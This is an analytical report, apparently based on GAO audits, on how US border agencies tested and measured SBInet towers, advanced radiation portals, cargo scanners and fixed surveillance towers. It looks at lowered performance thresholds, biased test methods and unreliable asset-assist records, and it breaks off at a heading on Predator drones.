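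Many of these cuts were sensible, because some requirements duplicated others and a large number became unnecessary when CBP decided to use an existing DHS network instead of one designed by Boeing. CBP made other cuts because the equipment could not meet the requirements. The ground sensors were supposed to tell people, vehicles and animals apart, and the radar was supposed to tell people from vehicles. The sensors could identify only possible vehicles and the radar could not distinguish between targets, so CBP let Boeing depart from both requirements. Operators then had to use the cameras to find out what the radar had detected.

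In March and April 2009, Border Patrol operators tried SBInet for about a week in good weather and judged its daytime cameras ineffective for identifying people beyond 5 kilometres, half the required range. The radar reached 10 kilometres instead of the required 20. On flat, open ground, halving a device's range reduces the area it covers to a quarter. Programme officials said they planned upgrades but intended to excuse the shortfalls in both the cameras and the radar in the meantime. They put some of the operators' complaints down to unfamiliarity with the system. The Border Patrol replied that the participants had used similar equipment and had received two days of training.

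The most important change came in November 2008, when the programme office lowered the minimum values for all three of SBInet's key performance parameters. Boeing was still testing components at the time.

| Measure | Earlier minimum | Minimum from November 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of targets detected | 95% | 70% |
| Share of detected targets correctly identified | 95% | 70% |
| Operational availability | 95% | 85% |
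| Share of targets both detected and identified | 90% | 49% |
| The same, allowing for time out of service | 86% | 42% |

GAO calculated the 49 per cent by multiplying the two 70 per cent thresholds. The last row extends the calculation to cover downtime, assuming that the detection and identification figures apply only while the system is working and that people cross at the same rate when it is not. On that basis, the system could fail to detect or identify 58 of every 100 targets and still meet all three minimums. Under the earlier values, it could miss about 14.

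The 49 per cent figure was a minimum acceptable rate, and nobody had measured it in the field. Some coverage did not make this distinction. The Washington Times reported Stana as saying that SBInet was supposed to identify 95 per cent of incursions but succeeded only 50 per cent of the time. The 50 per cent figure closely matches the minimum GAO calculated to be acceptable, and GAO's later account of the field test gives no measured rate.

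### Passing a lower bar

Suppose a tower detects 80 per cent of the people who cross its area and operators correctly identify 80 per cent of those, or 64 per cent overall. It would have failed both tests in October 2008 and passed both in December, although agents would have caught no more people. If the contractor then fitted a cheaper camera and the overall rate fell to 60 per cent, the system could still pass. It also cannot fail a requirement that CBP has dropped, even if operators have to do by eye what the machine was supposed to do.

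A pass is therefore informative only to people who know the standard and how testers applied it. Members of Congress who had heard the original promise could easily have taken a pass under the new rules as proof that Boeing had kept it.

The head of the programme said that officials had not understood agents' needs well enough when they set the original values. That may be true, and a buyer should be free to correct an unrealistic target. A detection rate of 70 per cent might have been enough to help agents, but the programme office could not show this because it had not worked out what benefit to expect from any level of performance. Officials agreed with GAO that the new minimums fell short of expectations. A sound revision would have been based on what agents could do with a given detection rate, and made before test results gave anyone a reason to prefer a lower figure. The programme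 would also have reported results against both the old and new minimums.

None of the three parameters limited false alarms, so a radar that filled the screen with clutter could have met all three. Accepting a lower detection rate can be worthwhile if it greatly reduces false alarms. SBInet's managers lowered the detection requirement without limiting false alarms in return, at least among the requirements that could stop the programme.

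### Boeing's progress reports

DHS also had trouble measuring Boeing's progress. It relied on earned value management, a method that compares the value of the work planned, the value of the work completed and the money spent. If a contractor planned to finish $10 million of work by June but finished $6 million and spent $9 million, it is $4 million behind schedule and $3 million over budget. The method depends on an agreed plan, called a baseline, and on accurate cost figures.

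GAO found that DHS had let Boeing work on some SBInet orders for several months without a validated baseline. Later baselines left out some of the work, and the monthly reports were regularly incomplete or contained anomalies. Officials explained that the scope of the work kept changing and that Boeing entered estimates for its subcontractors' costs, then adjusted them when the real figures arrived. If the estimates are too low, a project can appear to be within budget for months until a large adjustment shows that it is not. The overall schedule was also unreliable. GAO had found in its May audit that it omitted 71 of the 125 activities in the programme's own breakdown of the work, partly because Boeing's scheduling system could not include work that Boeing was not under contract to do.

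DHS accepted GAO's recommendations but disputed some of GAO's findings about the progress data. DHS was responsible for much of the problem because it let work start without baselines and kept changing what it wanted. It also rejected some of Boeing's deliverables without adequately explaining why.

### Agents put the towers to use

The Border Patrol began using the Tucson towers in February 2010 and the Ajo towers in August. In October and November the US Army's Test and Evaluation Command, which was independent of Boeing and CBP, ran the operational test at Tucson with Border Patrol operators and field agents. GAO's *Arizona Border Surveillance Technology* (2011) summarises the results.

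The Army rated SBInet "effective with limitations". The system's ability to detect, identify and classify targets fell below the initial benchmarks for acceptance, and rough terrain and bad weather reduced it further. The radar produced an average of 26,000 hits a day, about one every three seconds, and thousands of them were extraneous. One moving object can presumably produce several hits, so these figures do not give the system's precision, but there were more hits than operators could manage. Operators had no standard procedure for dealing with unwanted hits and had not learned how to use the software that filtered them. The Army also rated the system "not operationally suitable" because it was unreliable.

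Agents still liked SBInet, saying in questionnaires that it made them safer and greatly improved their knowledge of their surroundings. But the Army concluded that the number of interceptions was only slightly different from what it would have been without the system, and that the Border Patrol still needed its field agents about as much as before.

Both findings can be right. An operator who sees eight people on a trail can warn the two agents walking towards them, which makes the agents safer even if they would have found the group anyway. But the questionnaires, which 17 operators and 10 field agents completed at the end of the test, did not measure how many people crossed unseen. The Army's conclusion about interceptions is also limited because it comes from one site over about two months, and agents may have become better at using the system later. CBP made that argument, telling GAO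 that operators had learned to recognise the causes of unwanted radar hits.

CBP said that many of the failures behind the Army's poor reliability rating were routine restarts, which it was working to reduce. Boeing reported that the system worked more than 96 per cent of the time during one week in January 2011, above the 85 per cent minimum. This is consistent with the Army's rating, because a system that restarted 40 times a week for ten minutes each time would be available for 96 per cent of the week, but operators might lose track of people 40 times. Boeing's logistics manager said that judging long-term reliability would take a full year of data.

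### Why DHS cancelled the programme

Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, ordered a review of SBInet in January 2010 because of its delays and doubts about its value. In March, eleven days after DHS received a draft of GAO's May audit, she froze funding for everything beyond Tucson and Ajo. The review included an analysis of whether the towers were worth their cost. DHS acknowledged that it did not do a comprehensive analysis of this kind until 2010, four years after hiring Boeing.

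The Homeland Security Studies and Analysis Institute, a government-funded research centre, compared fixed towers, mobile surveillance equipment, hand-held devices and drones in four representative areas of Arizona. It found that no single technology suited the whole border and that towers were the most effective choice only in some places, such as open or rolling country. The researchers had only six weeks for the first phase. They did not consider towns or combinations of technologies, and they added the option of buying nothing new only in a second phase. The study's leaders told GAO that this addition did not change the conclusions.

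Napolitano ended the programme in January 2011, saying there was no "one-size-fits-all" solution for the border. The Army's results did not influence the decision, because DHS was not briefed on them until March. The department had spent nearly $1 billion and cancelled the programme without independent evidence of how the system performed in the field.

The usual measure of the failure, $1 billion for 53 miles or about $19 million a mile, exaggerates the price of the towers. The order for installing Block 1 at the two sites cost about $164 million, or roughly $3 million a mile. Much of the remaining money paid for design, software and management, and a longer deployment would have spread those costs over more miles. Neither figure shows whether the system was worth buying, because CBP had never defined its benefits. Officials argued that they needed experience with Block 1 before they could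 estimate the benefits. GAO saw the value of learning from an early version but questioned spending more than $1 billion to do it. CBP already had an early version in Project 28, which had been running since February 2008, and could have used it to measure what radar towers added to arrests and safety before committing to the rest.

### The case for SBInet

Boeing said in its defence that it had delivered "unprecedented capabilities" that made agents safer and more efficient, and Border Patrol officials broadly agreed. They told GAO that the towers gave them continuous surveillance where they had previously had none. Operators could use the cameras to check whether a ground sensor had detected a real threat, which dispatchers often could not do under ISIS. Agents could also choose where to intercept a group. At a March 2010 congressional hearing on the testing, covered by Biesecker, the programme's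 director, Mark Borkowski, said that GAO's data were nearly a year old and that the system had not crashed during its first month of use. Randolph Hite, who led GAO's audit, agreed that the testing had succeeded in one respect, uncovering defects.

Hite's concession is fair, because without those tests DHS might have put up towers whose workstations kept crashing. But finding a defect helps only if somebody fixes it and tests the repair under realistic conditions. In May 2009 officials told the review board that they had resolved or worked around the radar clutter. About 17 months later, Army testers found operators overwhelmed by unwanted radar hits, partly because of the weather. If Boeing and CBP had required the radar to pass a full-area test in bad weather, with a limit on false detections, they would probably have learned much sooner that the problem remained.

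The agents' continued use of the towers is weaker evidence for SBInet than it seems, because they were comparing it with the ageing equipment it had replaced, not with other things the same money could have bought. Their reports make it likely that the towers improved safety and awareness, which arrest figures would miss, but they do not show that these benefits justified the cost. The Army's finding on interceptions suggests that the main promised benefit was small. Cancelling the expansion was the right decision on the evidence available, and GAO later called it "a prudent course of action".

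CBP kept the 15 radar and camera towers, which would cost an estimated $18 million a year or less to operate and maintain. Because it considered the programme over, it had no plan at first to correct the problems the Army had found, although the towers stood on the part of the Arizona border with the highest risk of illegal entry. After GAO raised the matter, CBP said in August 2011 that the Border Patrol was considering a plan. By then CBP was preparing to buy more fixed towers for Arizona, and its officials described their expected capabilities as essentially the same as those of Block 1.

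## Advanced radiation portals: a dispute over how the tests were run

While Boeing was building SBInet between the official border crossings, another part of DHS was trying to replace the radiation detectors at the crossings. SBInet's testers rewrote their procedures during testing, whereas the manufacturers of the new detectors practised on the test materials beforehand. GAO called the detector tests biased, and the office that ran them disagreed. The dispute continued until DHS cancelled the programme in 2011. GAO published its main reviews of the programme under the title *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*.

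### Why a load of tiles sets off an alarm

A radiation portal is a pair of upright panels that trucks drive between at a seaport or land crossing. The older type, which CBP began installing in 2002, uses plastic to detect gamma rays and helium tubes to detect neutrons. It sounds an alarm when the radiation passes a set level, but it gives officers little idea of the source.

Many ordinary goods are slightly radioactive. David Huizenga, whose Department of Energy office installed portals at foreign borders, told a House subcommittee in 2007 that a large load of ceramic tile or cat litter can trigger an alarm. Highly enriched uranium, which terrorists could use in a nuclear weapon, gives off a weaker signal than plutonium. CBP can cut false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but the portals may then miss uranium.

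An alarm in this first check, called primary inspection, sends the truck to secondary inspection. There it passes through another portal, and an officer scans the container with a handheld identifier. If the result is unclear, the officer sends the readings to CBP's scientists or searches the container. Secondary inspection typically takes about 15 minutes, according to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2006).

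The portals at Los Angeles and Long Beach produced up to about 600 false alarms a day, according to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009). At 15 minutes each, inspections would take up to about 150 hours a day, or nearly 19 eight-hour shifts if one officer handles each truck. CBP wanted to free those officers for other work. But its officials also said that the existing system did not significantly affect commerce and gave the best coverage available (Aloise and Rhodes, *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, 2007).

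### A portal that names the material

The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal (ASP) measured the energy of gamma rays as well as their number. Radioactive materials emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so software could compare the pattern of energies, called a spectrum, with a library of known materials. If it recognised tile, the truck could leave without a secondary inspection. The handheld identifiers already worked this way, but the ASP had much larger detectors, better software and a bigger library.

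The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office (DNDO), which DHS set up in 2005, ran the programme. In July 2006 it awarded three companies, Raytheon, Thermo and Canberra, contracts worth up to $1.2 billion. Estimates of the price difference depended on which costs they included.

| Cost of one portal | Older plastic portal | ASP |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price, 2006 | $55,000 | $377,000 |
| Lifetime cost including installation, GAO's 2008 estimate | $308,000 | $822,000 |
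| Ten-year cost including installation and upkeep, DNDO's 2009 estimate | about $600,000 | about $1.2 million |

The ASP cost nearly seven times as much to buy but only two to three times as much over its life, because both types are expensive to install and run.

DNDO justified the purchase in 2006 with an analysis that assumed the ASP would identify highly enriched uranium 95 per cent of the time. In DNDO's 2005 tests, prototypes from the three winning companies had identified unconcealed uranium 70 to 88 per cent of the time. When testers masked the uranium with harmless radioactive material, the scores fell to 53, 45 and 17 per cent. DNDO told GAO that it expected the portals to reach 95 per cent eventually, but it did not say how or when.

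The analysis counted the savings from fewer false alarms but not the cost of missing weapons material. That omission matters more for the ASP than for the plastic portal. If uranium is hidden in a load of tile, a plastic portal that detects the radiation sends the truck to secondary inspection, where an officer may find the uranium. An ASP that recognises only the tile lets the truck go without that inspection.

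In October 2006 Congress barred DHS from buying the ASP in bulk until the Secretary certified that it would bring "a significant increase in operational effectiveness". DNDO aimed to have the certificate by 26 June 2007.

### Practising on the test materials

In February and March 2007, DNDO ran tests at the Nevada Test Site that were meant to support certification. Before the formal runs it held what it called dry runs and dress rehearsals, in which the manufacturers collected readings from the materials and adjusted their software. Aloise and Rhodes, then GAO's director for natural resources and its chief technologist, found that almost all the materials in the formal tests, and most of the combinations, were identical to those the manufacturers had already seen. They called the methods biased and the tests a "developmental demonstration".

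At the September 2007 hearing where Huizenga also testified, Rhodes compared dangerous material hidden behind harmless material to one candle behind another. Someone who knows how bright the front candle is can subtract its light to find the brightness of the one behind, but a customs officer does not know in advance what the harmless material will be.

The subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, cited a DNDO diagram showing that nine of the 16 materials in the dry runs had reappeared in the formal tests. He compared this to giving a student nine of 16 answers. Vayl Oxford, DNDO's director, confirmed the number but denied that the tests were biased. Stupak's comparison may have understated the problem, because the effect on scores depends on the share of the formal test materials that the manufacturers had seen before. If the formal tests used ten materials, including those nine, the manufacturers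 had seen 90 per cent of them, which would fit GAO's "almost all".

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose smugglers could hide uranium in 100 kinds of cargo, and the software initially identifies it in each kind half the time. A manufacturer practises on ten kinds and adjusts the software until it succeeds 95 per cent of the time with those, without improving on the other 90. If the formal test uses nine of the practised kinds and one new one, the expected score is (9 × 95 + 50) ÷ 10, or 90.5 per cent. Across all 100 kinds, the expected success rate is (10 × 95 + 90 × 50) ÷ 100, or 54.5 per cent. AI researchers keep test data separate from training data to avoid inflated scores of this kind.

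Real adjustments might also have helped with unfamiliar cargoes, so the Nevada scores do not prove that the portals were poor. The manufacturers needed real readings to develop their software, but DNDO was wrong to reuse the materials behind those readings in the tests meant to support a purchase.

Two other choices favoured the new portal. Energy Department and laboratory officials had warned DNDO in November 2006 that its masking materials emitted too little radiation to hide nuclear material. DNDO replied that it could not obtain stronger ones before the June deadline, and later said its materials matched average emissions at a New York container terminal. But smugglers can choose a load well above average, so an average load does not test a detector's limits. When a handheld reading is unclear, CBP officers send it to CBP's scientists. DNDO also left this step out of the tests, which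 probably made the existing system look worse than it was.

### How DNDO defended its results

In *Opening Statement*, Oxford (2007) described a "very rigorous" campaign of about 100,000 test runs, planned with experts from CBP, the Department of Energy and several national laboratories. More runs make a score more precise, but they do not correct for the use of familiar materials in the tests. In the example above, 100,000 runs would have confirmed the 90.5 per cent.

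DNDO's better defence was a set of "special tests" that Sandia National Laboratories ran with 12 new combinations of materials. Neither the manufacturers nor the operators knew what was in the containers. Sandia reported no sign that anyone had manipulated the ASP's performance. GAO replied that it had criticised the methods and had not accused anyone of altering data. Both were probably right, since practice can inflate a score without anyone falsifying a reading. The special tests could not settle the dispute because Sandia made only a few runs of each combination, and some of the nuclear materials were ones the manufacturers used to calibrate their portals every day.

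DNDO had a similar problem with another batch of tests from early 2007, called Phase 3. It designed them to improve the software, with one to ten runs of each, and wrote in its plan that the results would not support a purchase. In September 2007 Oxford told Congress that the results could support one. According to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2008), DNDO's report on the tests stated that one ASP had identified a material 50 per cent of the time, but so few runs showed only that the true rate was between about 15 and 85 per cent. Even five successes in five runs showed only that the rate was probably at least 60 per cent, because a portal that works 60 per cent of the time has a 0.6⁵, or 8 per cent, chance of succeeding five times in a row.

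DHS objected that the report had explained near the beginning that it used few runs in order to cover a wider range of materials. That was a sensible way to look for weaknesses. But the report later described the three ASPs as "statistically indistinguishable", which readers could easily have taken to mean that they performed equally well. A test with so few runs would probably have missed even a large difference.

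### Shielding and the misleading average

In July 2008, DNDO, CBP and DHS managers finally defined what would count as a significant increase in effectiveness. For primary inspection, the ASP had to detect highly enriched uranium better than the plastic portals did at their current settings. It also had to send at least 80 per cent fewer trucks with only naturally radioactive cargo to secondary inspection. For secondary inspection, it had to misidentify weapons material no more than half as often as the handheld devices did.

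DNDO repeated the Nevada tests that summer and corrected most of the earlier faults. It kept the manufacturers out, held no practice runs with the nuclear materials and had CBP officers operate the handheld identifiers. GAO found the results more credible but less favourable to the ASP. The ASP detected uranium better than the plastic portal only when the shielding, material that absorbs radiation, was close to the light level in the Energy Department's guidance. Both portals usually detected the uranium with slightly less shielding and had difficulty with slightly more. Officials had chosen the guidance level because the plastic portals could not detect certain materials through anything heavier, and the guidance included no estimate of what smugglers could do.

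A gain against lightly shielded targets may not carry over to heavily shielded ones, because each extra centimetre of iron absorbs a roughly constant share of the remaining gamma rays. A better detector can work with a weaker signal, so it can work through thicker iron, but no software can identify radiation that does not reach the detector.

An average across many tests can hide this. *Evaluating Testing, Costs, and Benefits of Advanced Spectroscopic Portals* (2011), the programme review that Congress requested from the US National Research Council, uses a made-up example to show how.

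| Iron shielding (cm) | Test runs | ASP identifies | Handheld identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | 100% | 67% |
| 12 | 6 | 100% | 33% |
| 16 | 9 | 67% | 0% |
| 20 | 9 | 33% | 0% |
| 24 | 9 | 0% | 0% |

Averaging all 51 runs, as DNDO did with its real results, gives the ASP 65 per cent and the handheld 35 per cent. These figures depend heavily on which thicknesses of iron the testers used most. If they had tested only 8, 12 and 16 centimetres, with equal numbers of runs, the scores would have been 89 and 33 per cent. If they had tested only 20 and 24 centimetres, the scores would have been 17 per cent and zero. The committee preferred to say that the ASP could see through 8 more centimetres of iron, a statement that holds throughout the example and has a physical meaning.

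A smuggler could cancel that advantage by adding 8 centimetres of iron. The committee pointed out that the new portal might still help, because an X-ray machine might then reveal the thicker shield. The portal's value therefore depended on what other inspections CBP carried out.

The committee also argued that physical tests could never cover enough combinations of cargo, shielding and nuclear material. In 2009 it recommended predicting the portal's performance with computer models, checking the models with physical tests, and then using the models to choose the next tests. DNDO later modelled the handheld identifiers for five weeks, but not the ASP. It also postponed a set of simulations until after certification. These would have added the signals of nuclear materials to recordings of real cargo. DHS told GAO that its physical tests were sufficient without the simulations.

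### Failure at the ports

CBP tried the ASP on real cargo in January 2009 and stopped after about two weeks because it sent more trucks to secondary inspection than the plastic portals did. Engineers then raised the software's alarm threshold. In a second trial that summer, the ASP sent about 70 per cent fewer trucks to secondary inspection, according to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013), but the requirement was 80 per cent.

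The remaining alarms were also more disruptive because most of them falsely indicated nuclear weapons material, and officers had to inspect each of those trucks thoroughly before releasing it. If the same proportions held at Los Angeles and Long Beach, 600 alarms a day would have fallen to 180, but more than 90 of those would have been false warnings of weapons material. The 80 per cent rule counted trucks, not the time officers spent on them, so it would have missed much of this extra work. GAO also noted that repeated false warnings could make officers sceptical of later ones.

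During the same trial, an ASP shut down without alerting the officer. No cargo went unscreened, because CBP was running its older portals alongside. In normal use, officers would have kept sending trucks through a detector that wasn't working.

DHS kept the 80 per cent requirement, whereas CBP had lowered SBInet's minimum values. In February 2010 Secretary Napolitano gave up on using the ASP for primary inspection. DNDO still hoped to use it for secondary inspection, at a cost of about $350 million, and its acting director said that results so far had met the criteria for that use by wide margins. But in a third trial that autumn, the ASP failed six of CBP's ten criteria for field use. It did not always start in the morning or run for a full day, and direct sunlight interfered with it at certain times. It also raised so many false alarms for hidden nuclear material that CBP sometimes suspended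 the trial to clear the queue of trucks.

Napolitano cancelled the programme in October 2011. One reason DNDO gave was weak. It said trucks could not average the 2 miles an hour the portal needed in secondary inspection, but it could not show GAO any analysis to support this, and its acting director later testified that trucks could be held to that speed at state weigh stations. DNDO also concluded after the third trial that it had put the ASP in the wrong operating mode, so the trial may have understated how well the ASP could identify materials. But a better mode would not have fixed the machine's failure to start, and its poor reliability alone made the cancellation reasonable.

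The National Research Council committee had meanwhile pointed to a cheaper option. At its suggestion, DNDO sent handheld readings from the 2008 tests to Sandia, which analysed them with software that DHS already owned. The handhelds performed much better with this software. They did better than the ASP in some cases and worse in others, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. DNDO put the ten-year cost of a handheld at about $27,000. The comparison had limits, because CBP had not yet automated the software and officers under test were probably more careful than officers on a busy shift. But DNDO had ruled out improved handhelds without analysing them.

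DNDO had no plans to review what had gone wrong until a senior DHS official ordered it to. It finished the review with CBP in November 2012 and listed 32 lessons. One was that managers should not believe in a programme so strongly that they ignore early signs of trouble.

### X-ray scanners and the data CBP reports

CBP also uses X-ray and gamma-ray scanners, which produce an image of a vehicle's contents and can reveal drugs and hidden people. It has had large scanners since 1996, mostly for vehicles that officers had picked out for secondary inspection. In 2020 it began installing them ahead of the inspection booth, to scan far more vehicles. GAO reviewed the programme in September 2025 and summarised its findings to Congress in January 2026.

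The best performance data are on whether the scanners are in working order. CBP keeps a daily list of breakdowns and records each scanner's operational availability. In fiscal year 2024, average availability was 90 per cent against a target of 95 per cent, and just over half of the scanners met the target. CBP added penalties to its maintenance contracts in September 2024. But availability does not measure how much officers use a scanner. GAO visited four field offices that had scanners ahead of the booths, and officials at all four said they did not always have enough staff to use them fully.

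In 2015 CBP set two other key performance parameters for the scanners. The first requires CBP to inspect all high-risk commercial vehicles and containers, and the second requires it to keep inspecting all targeted containers, cargo and international mail. CBP has not defined "high-risk" or explained how to measure the second requirement, and it has reported no results for either. Officials told GAO they did not know how the agency had meant to measure them. Without a definition, CBP could meet the first requirement by classing fewer trucks as high-risk.

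None of the three parameters covers how often officers find contraband in the images. CBP scanned 8 per cent of passenger vehicles in fiscal year 2024, up from 2 per cent in 2020, and 27 per cent of commercial vehicles, up from 16 per cent. If officers spotted 80 per cent of the drug loads they scanned, and smugglers used vehicles at random, the passenger scans would expose about 6 per cent of the loads in passenger vehicles. Officers also find drugs with dogs and by questioning drivers, so they catch more than they would with scanners alone. But smugglers can choose where to cross, and CBP's plans have no passenger scanners at nine crossings on the Mexican border, including San Ysidro in California, the busiest on either land border.

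In 2021, Congress required CBP to plan for scanning every vehicle and freight train at land crossings by 2027. By February 2025, 52 of the 153 scanners on order were fully operational, and CBP expected to finish installing the rest in December 2029. It estimated it would need 434 in all. The expected cost of installing one type of truck scanner had risen from $1.3 million in 2020 to at least $4.2 million in 2024. At the busiest crossings, CBP lacks space for the scanners, which can also interfere with nearby radiation detectors.

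CBP accepted GAO's recommendation to define and report on all three parameters, and said it would do so by setting performance measures in new contracts. That should work for availability, which a maintenance company can improve. But a contractor doesn't control how many officers CBP assigns or which trucks they select, and both affect the share of high-risk trucks inspected.

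## Fixed towers and Predator drones: crediting arrests to technology

In January 2011, the month DHS cancelled SBInet, CBP introduced the Arizona Border Surveillance Technology Plan to replace it. Boeing had tried to build SBInet as one connected system, but under the new plan CBP bought seven kinds of equipment separately and, where it could, ready-made. This approach saved money, but DHS also used it to justify testing the new radar towers, the most expensive item, less thoroughly than its own guidance required. Congress and GAO still wanted to know what the equipment achieved, and the Border Patrol's main record of that was the asset assist, an agent's note that a given technology or other asset had contributed to an arrest or seizure.

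### Seven purchases instead of one system

Three of the seven programmes accounted for 97 per cent of the plan's estimated cost, according to GAO's *Arizona Border Surveillance Technology Plan* (2014):

- Integrated Fixed Towers carry radar and cameras and send their data to a shared screen, much as SBInet's towers did.
- Remote Video Surveillance Systems are day and night cameras on poles, towers and buildings. They have no radar.
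- Mobile Surveillance Capability units are trucks with radar, cameras and a screen in the cab.

In August 2010 CBP estimated that the whole plan would cost $1.5 billion over ten years, which GAO described as a rough order-of-magnitude estimate. CBP officials later lowered it to between $500 million and $700 million, the Arizona Daily Star reported. In February 2014 CBP hired Elbit Systems of America, a subsidiary of an Israeli defence company, to supply up to 50 fixed towers for $145 million, including seven years of operation and maintenance.

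If Elbit built all 50 towers, each would cost about $2.9 million. SBInet's 15 towers had cost about $11 million each under the installation order alone. The comparison is rough, partly because CBP built the access roads for the new towers separately, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that buying existing equipment was much cheaper.

CBP deployed the technology slowly. It finished installing the Arizona video cameras in December 2016. By October 2017 it had put up 15 of 53 planned fixed towers and postponed the programme's completion from 2015 to 2020. It had also decided to use some of the new towers to replace SBInet's rather than extend coverage to a new area near Yuma.

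### A user test instead of an operational test

CBP's first draft of the test plan for the fixed towers did not include a robust operational test, on the grounds that the towers were existing products. The Border Patrol, whose agents would use them, asked for rigorous testing. In November 2013, DHS approved a compromise called a limited user test, in which agents would try the towers for 30 days at one site, Nogales, under much the same procedures as an operational test.

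The main differences were the number of sites and what the test would measure. The user test would measure "mission contribution", or how the towers helped agents do their job, rather than how well the towers met their requirements. The Army's test of SBInet had already shown that agents can find a tower helpful even if it falls short of its requirements.

DHS guidance calls for operational testing of even off-the-shelf products before full production, in the conditions where they will be used. GAO asked CBP to follow it. DHS's director of test and evaluation told GAO that a trial at one place on a clear, warm day without much wind would not represent days of rain, snow or lightning, and that results from Nogales would not necessarily apply to Tucson, where the terrain is different.

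DHS refused to change the plan. It said it had surveyed the market, watched other customers use such systems in the field and seen the bidders demonstrate theirs, so a full operational test would remove the benefit of buying an existing product. It also said that the Border Patrol would decide whether the first towers were ready before CBP installed more. Mark Borkowski, the CBP official in charge of buying the technology, told Congress that the demonstrations had been "very impressive", according to the Arizona Daily Star. According to FCW's *Agencies at odds over border tech* (2014), Rebecca Gambler, who directed the audit, told the same hearing that the plans were unclear about how CBP would ensure that the towers met agents' needs.

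DHS was right that a tower already in use elsewhere needs less testing than a new design, since its software is less likely to crash and its parts are known to work together. But its record elsewhere is weak evidence of how well its radar works among the hills and brush of southern Arizona, where terrain and weather had weakened SBInet's radar. DHS was also right to try one group of towers before installing the rest, provided the trial was hard enough to reveal a problem.

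CBP's other purchases under the plan show why such trials matter for existing products too. One of the two radar truck suppliers delivered two units that repeatedly failed to meet performance requirements in field tests, and CBP ended that supplier's contract. CBP also bought 15 portable radar units through an existing military contract, but the Border Patrol used them and decided they did not meet its needs. In 2017, a set of camera trucks failed to meet the design requirements of their contract.

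CBP held the user test at one site in October and November 2015, so it missed the summer thunderstorms and the coldest part of winter. In November 2017 the agency again declined to widen the testing, and GAO closed its recommendation as not implemented.

CBP asked the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory for an independent assessment of SBInet's old towers. In January 2013 the laboratory concluded that the towers were effective, had made agents safer and had improved their awareness of activity within view. It also recommended a more detailed assessment of the towers' impact, which CBP could not produce from its existing arrest records.

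### How an arrest becomes an asset assist

Agents record asset assists when they enter the details of an arrest or seizure in DHS's enforcement database. They choose from a menu that includes cameras, ground sensors, dog teams and aircraft, and they can list more than one. The agent entering the record may not know whether an operator first saw a group on a camera, on radar or after a sensor alert.

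Until June 2014, agents could leave blank the field for recording which asset had helped with an arrest. GAO examined 166,976 arrest events in the Tucson sector between October 2009 and June 2013 and found no asset recorded for 69 per cent of them. In the neighbouring Yuma sector, the figure was 87 per cent. The records did not show whether a blank meant that no asset had helped or that nobody had filled in the field.

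The figures for Tucson also show how better record-keeping can look like better technology.

| Arrest events, Tucson sector | Fiscal year 2010 | Fiscal year 2013, to June |
|---|---|---|
| Any asset recorded | 18% | 47% |
| Technology recorded | 8% | 26% |
| Within range of SBInet or remote video towers | 41% | 43% |

Over three years the share of arrests credited to technology more than tripled, while the share made within range of the main towers barely changed. Agents had more equipment by 2013, and those who had recently received SBInet were probably learning to use it, so some of the rise may be real. But agents were also recording assets of every kind far more often. Among arrests with any asset recorded, technology's share rose only from about 43 to 55 per cent.

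Location data can understate a tower's role, because a tower may contribute to an arrest made outside its range. Border Patrol officials pointed out that operators may spot a group near the border while agents wait to arrest it farther inland, where they have a tactical advantage.

In June 2014 the Border Patrol made the field compulsory, as GAO had recommended. In May 2016 it added fixed towers and other systems to the field's list of options. GAO's *Southwest Border Security* (2017) reports that between June and September that year, agents in the Rio Grande Valley sector of Texas credited fixed towers with nearly 500 assists, although the sector had no fixed towers. Auditors reported the error to headquarters, which said in December that it would raise it with the sector. Agents there were still recording assists from fixed towers the following May.

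Agents at one station in the Tucson sector did the opposite, recording assists from SBInet's towers as "other", although headquarters wanted them listed as Integrated Fixed Towers. Even following that rule would have combined Boeing's towers with Elbit's, so nobody could have used the records to tell whether the new towers were better than the ones they replaced. "Other" made up nearly 16 per cent of recorded assists in Tucson and 23 per cent in the Rio Grande Valley between October 2016 and May 2017.

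Officials told GAO that agents may have entered "other" so often because they misunderstood the task or rushed through it to get back to other duties. The Border Patrol's guidance consisted of two slide presentations, in which the only reason given for collecting the data was that the agency's chief required it. The agency did not use the records for planning, budgeting or measuring performance, and officials said they used them only to answer outside requests. Because nobody inside the agency relied on the figures, hundreds of assists credited to towers that did not exist could go unnoticed until an auditor checked.

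DHS agreed to issue better guidance. By March 2019 the Border Patrol could produce a report on how its technology had assisted agents, and in February 2020 officials told GAO that the data in it were reliable. After a January 2022 demonstration of a model the agency used to decide what equipment a station needed, GAO deemed its recommendation on data analysis implemented and closed it. A year earlier, however, the DHS inspector general had found that CBP still lacked a standard process and accurate data for assessing its technology, according to the trade news site HSToday.

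### Why an accurate count would still mislead

Suppose two stations each have a tower, 100 people cross near each of them every month, and agents record every assist correctly.

| In one month | Station A | Station B |
|---|---|---|
| People crossing | 100 | 100 |
| Arrests there would have been without the tower | 60 | 10 |
| Arrests with the tower | 62 | 30 |
| Asset assists credited to the tower | 50 | 25 |
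| Extra arrests because of the tower | 2 | 20 |

Station A lies in open country near a road, where agents already find most groups by following footprints. The tower there detects many of those groups first and is credited with an assist for each, but agents would have caught nearly all of them anyway. Station B covers a remote valley that agents seldom reach in time without a warning. The tower at Station A gets twice as many assists as the one at Station B, but produces only a tenth as many arrests that would not have happened without it.

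The number of assists also depends on how many people cross. If 200 people crossed near Station A and nothing else changed, its tower would be credited with 100 assists without having improved. If the tower at Station B led people to cross elsewhere, its assists would fall because it was working. Assist counts exclude groups that a tower detects when no agent is free to respond, and they are not reduced for the people it misses.

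Arrest records don't show how many arrests there would have been without the tower, which is the figure an evaluator most needs. An agency has to estimate it by comparing similar stretches of border with and without the equipment, or the same stretch with the equipment on and off. Border Patrol officials told GAO in 2017 that a new tracking system might eventually let them compare arrests and traffic before and after an installation. That would be better than counting assists, but the comparison could still be misleading if traffic changed for unrelated reasons.

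In 2014, officials cautioned GAO that assists could not show how much SBInet contributed to border security, because economic conditions and other factors also affected migration. They added that agents, not towers, made the arrests. The records could still help answer simpler questions, such as which equipment agents used and where they had stopped using it.

### Predator drones

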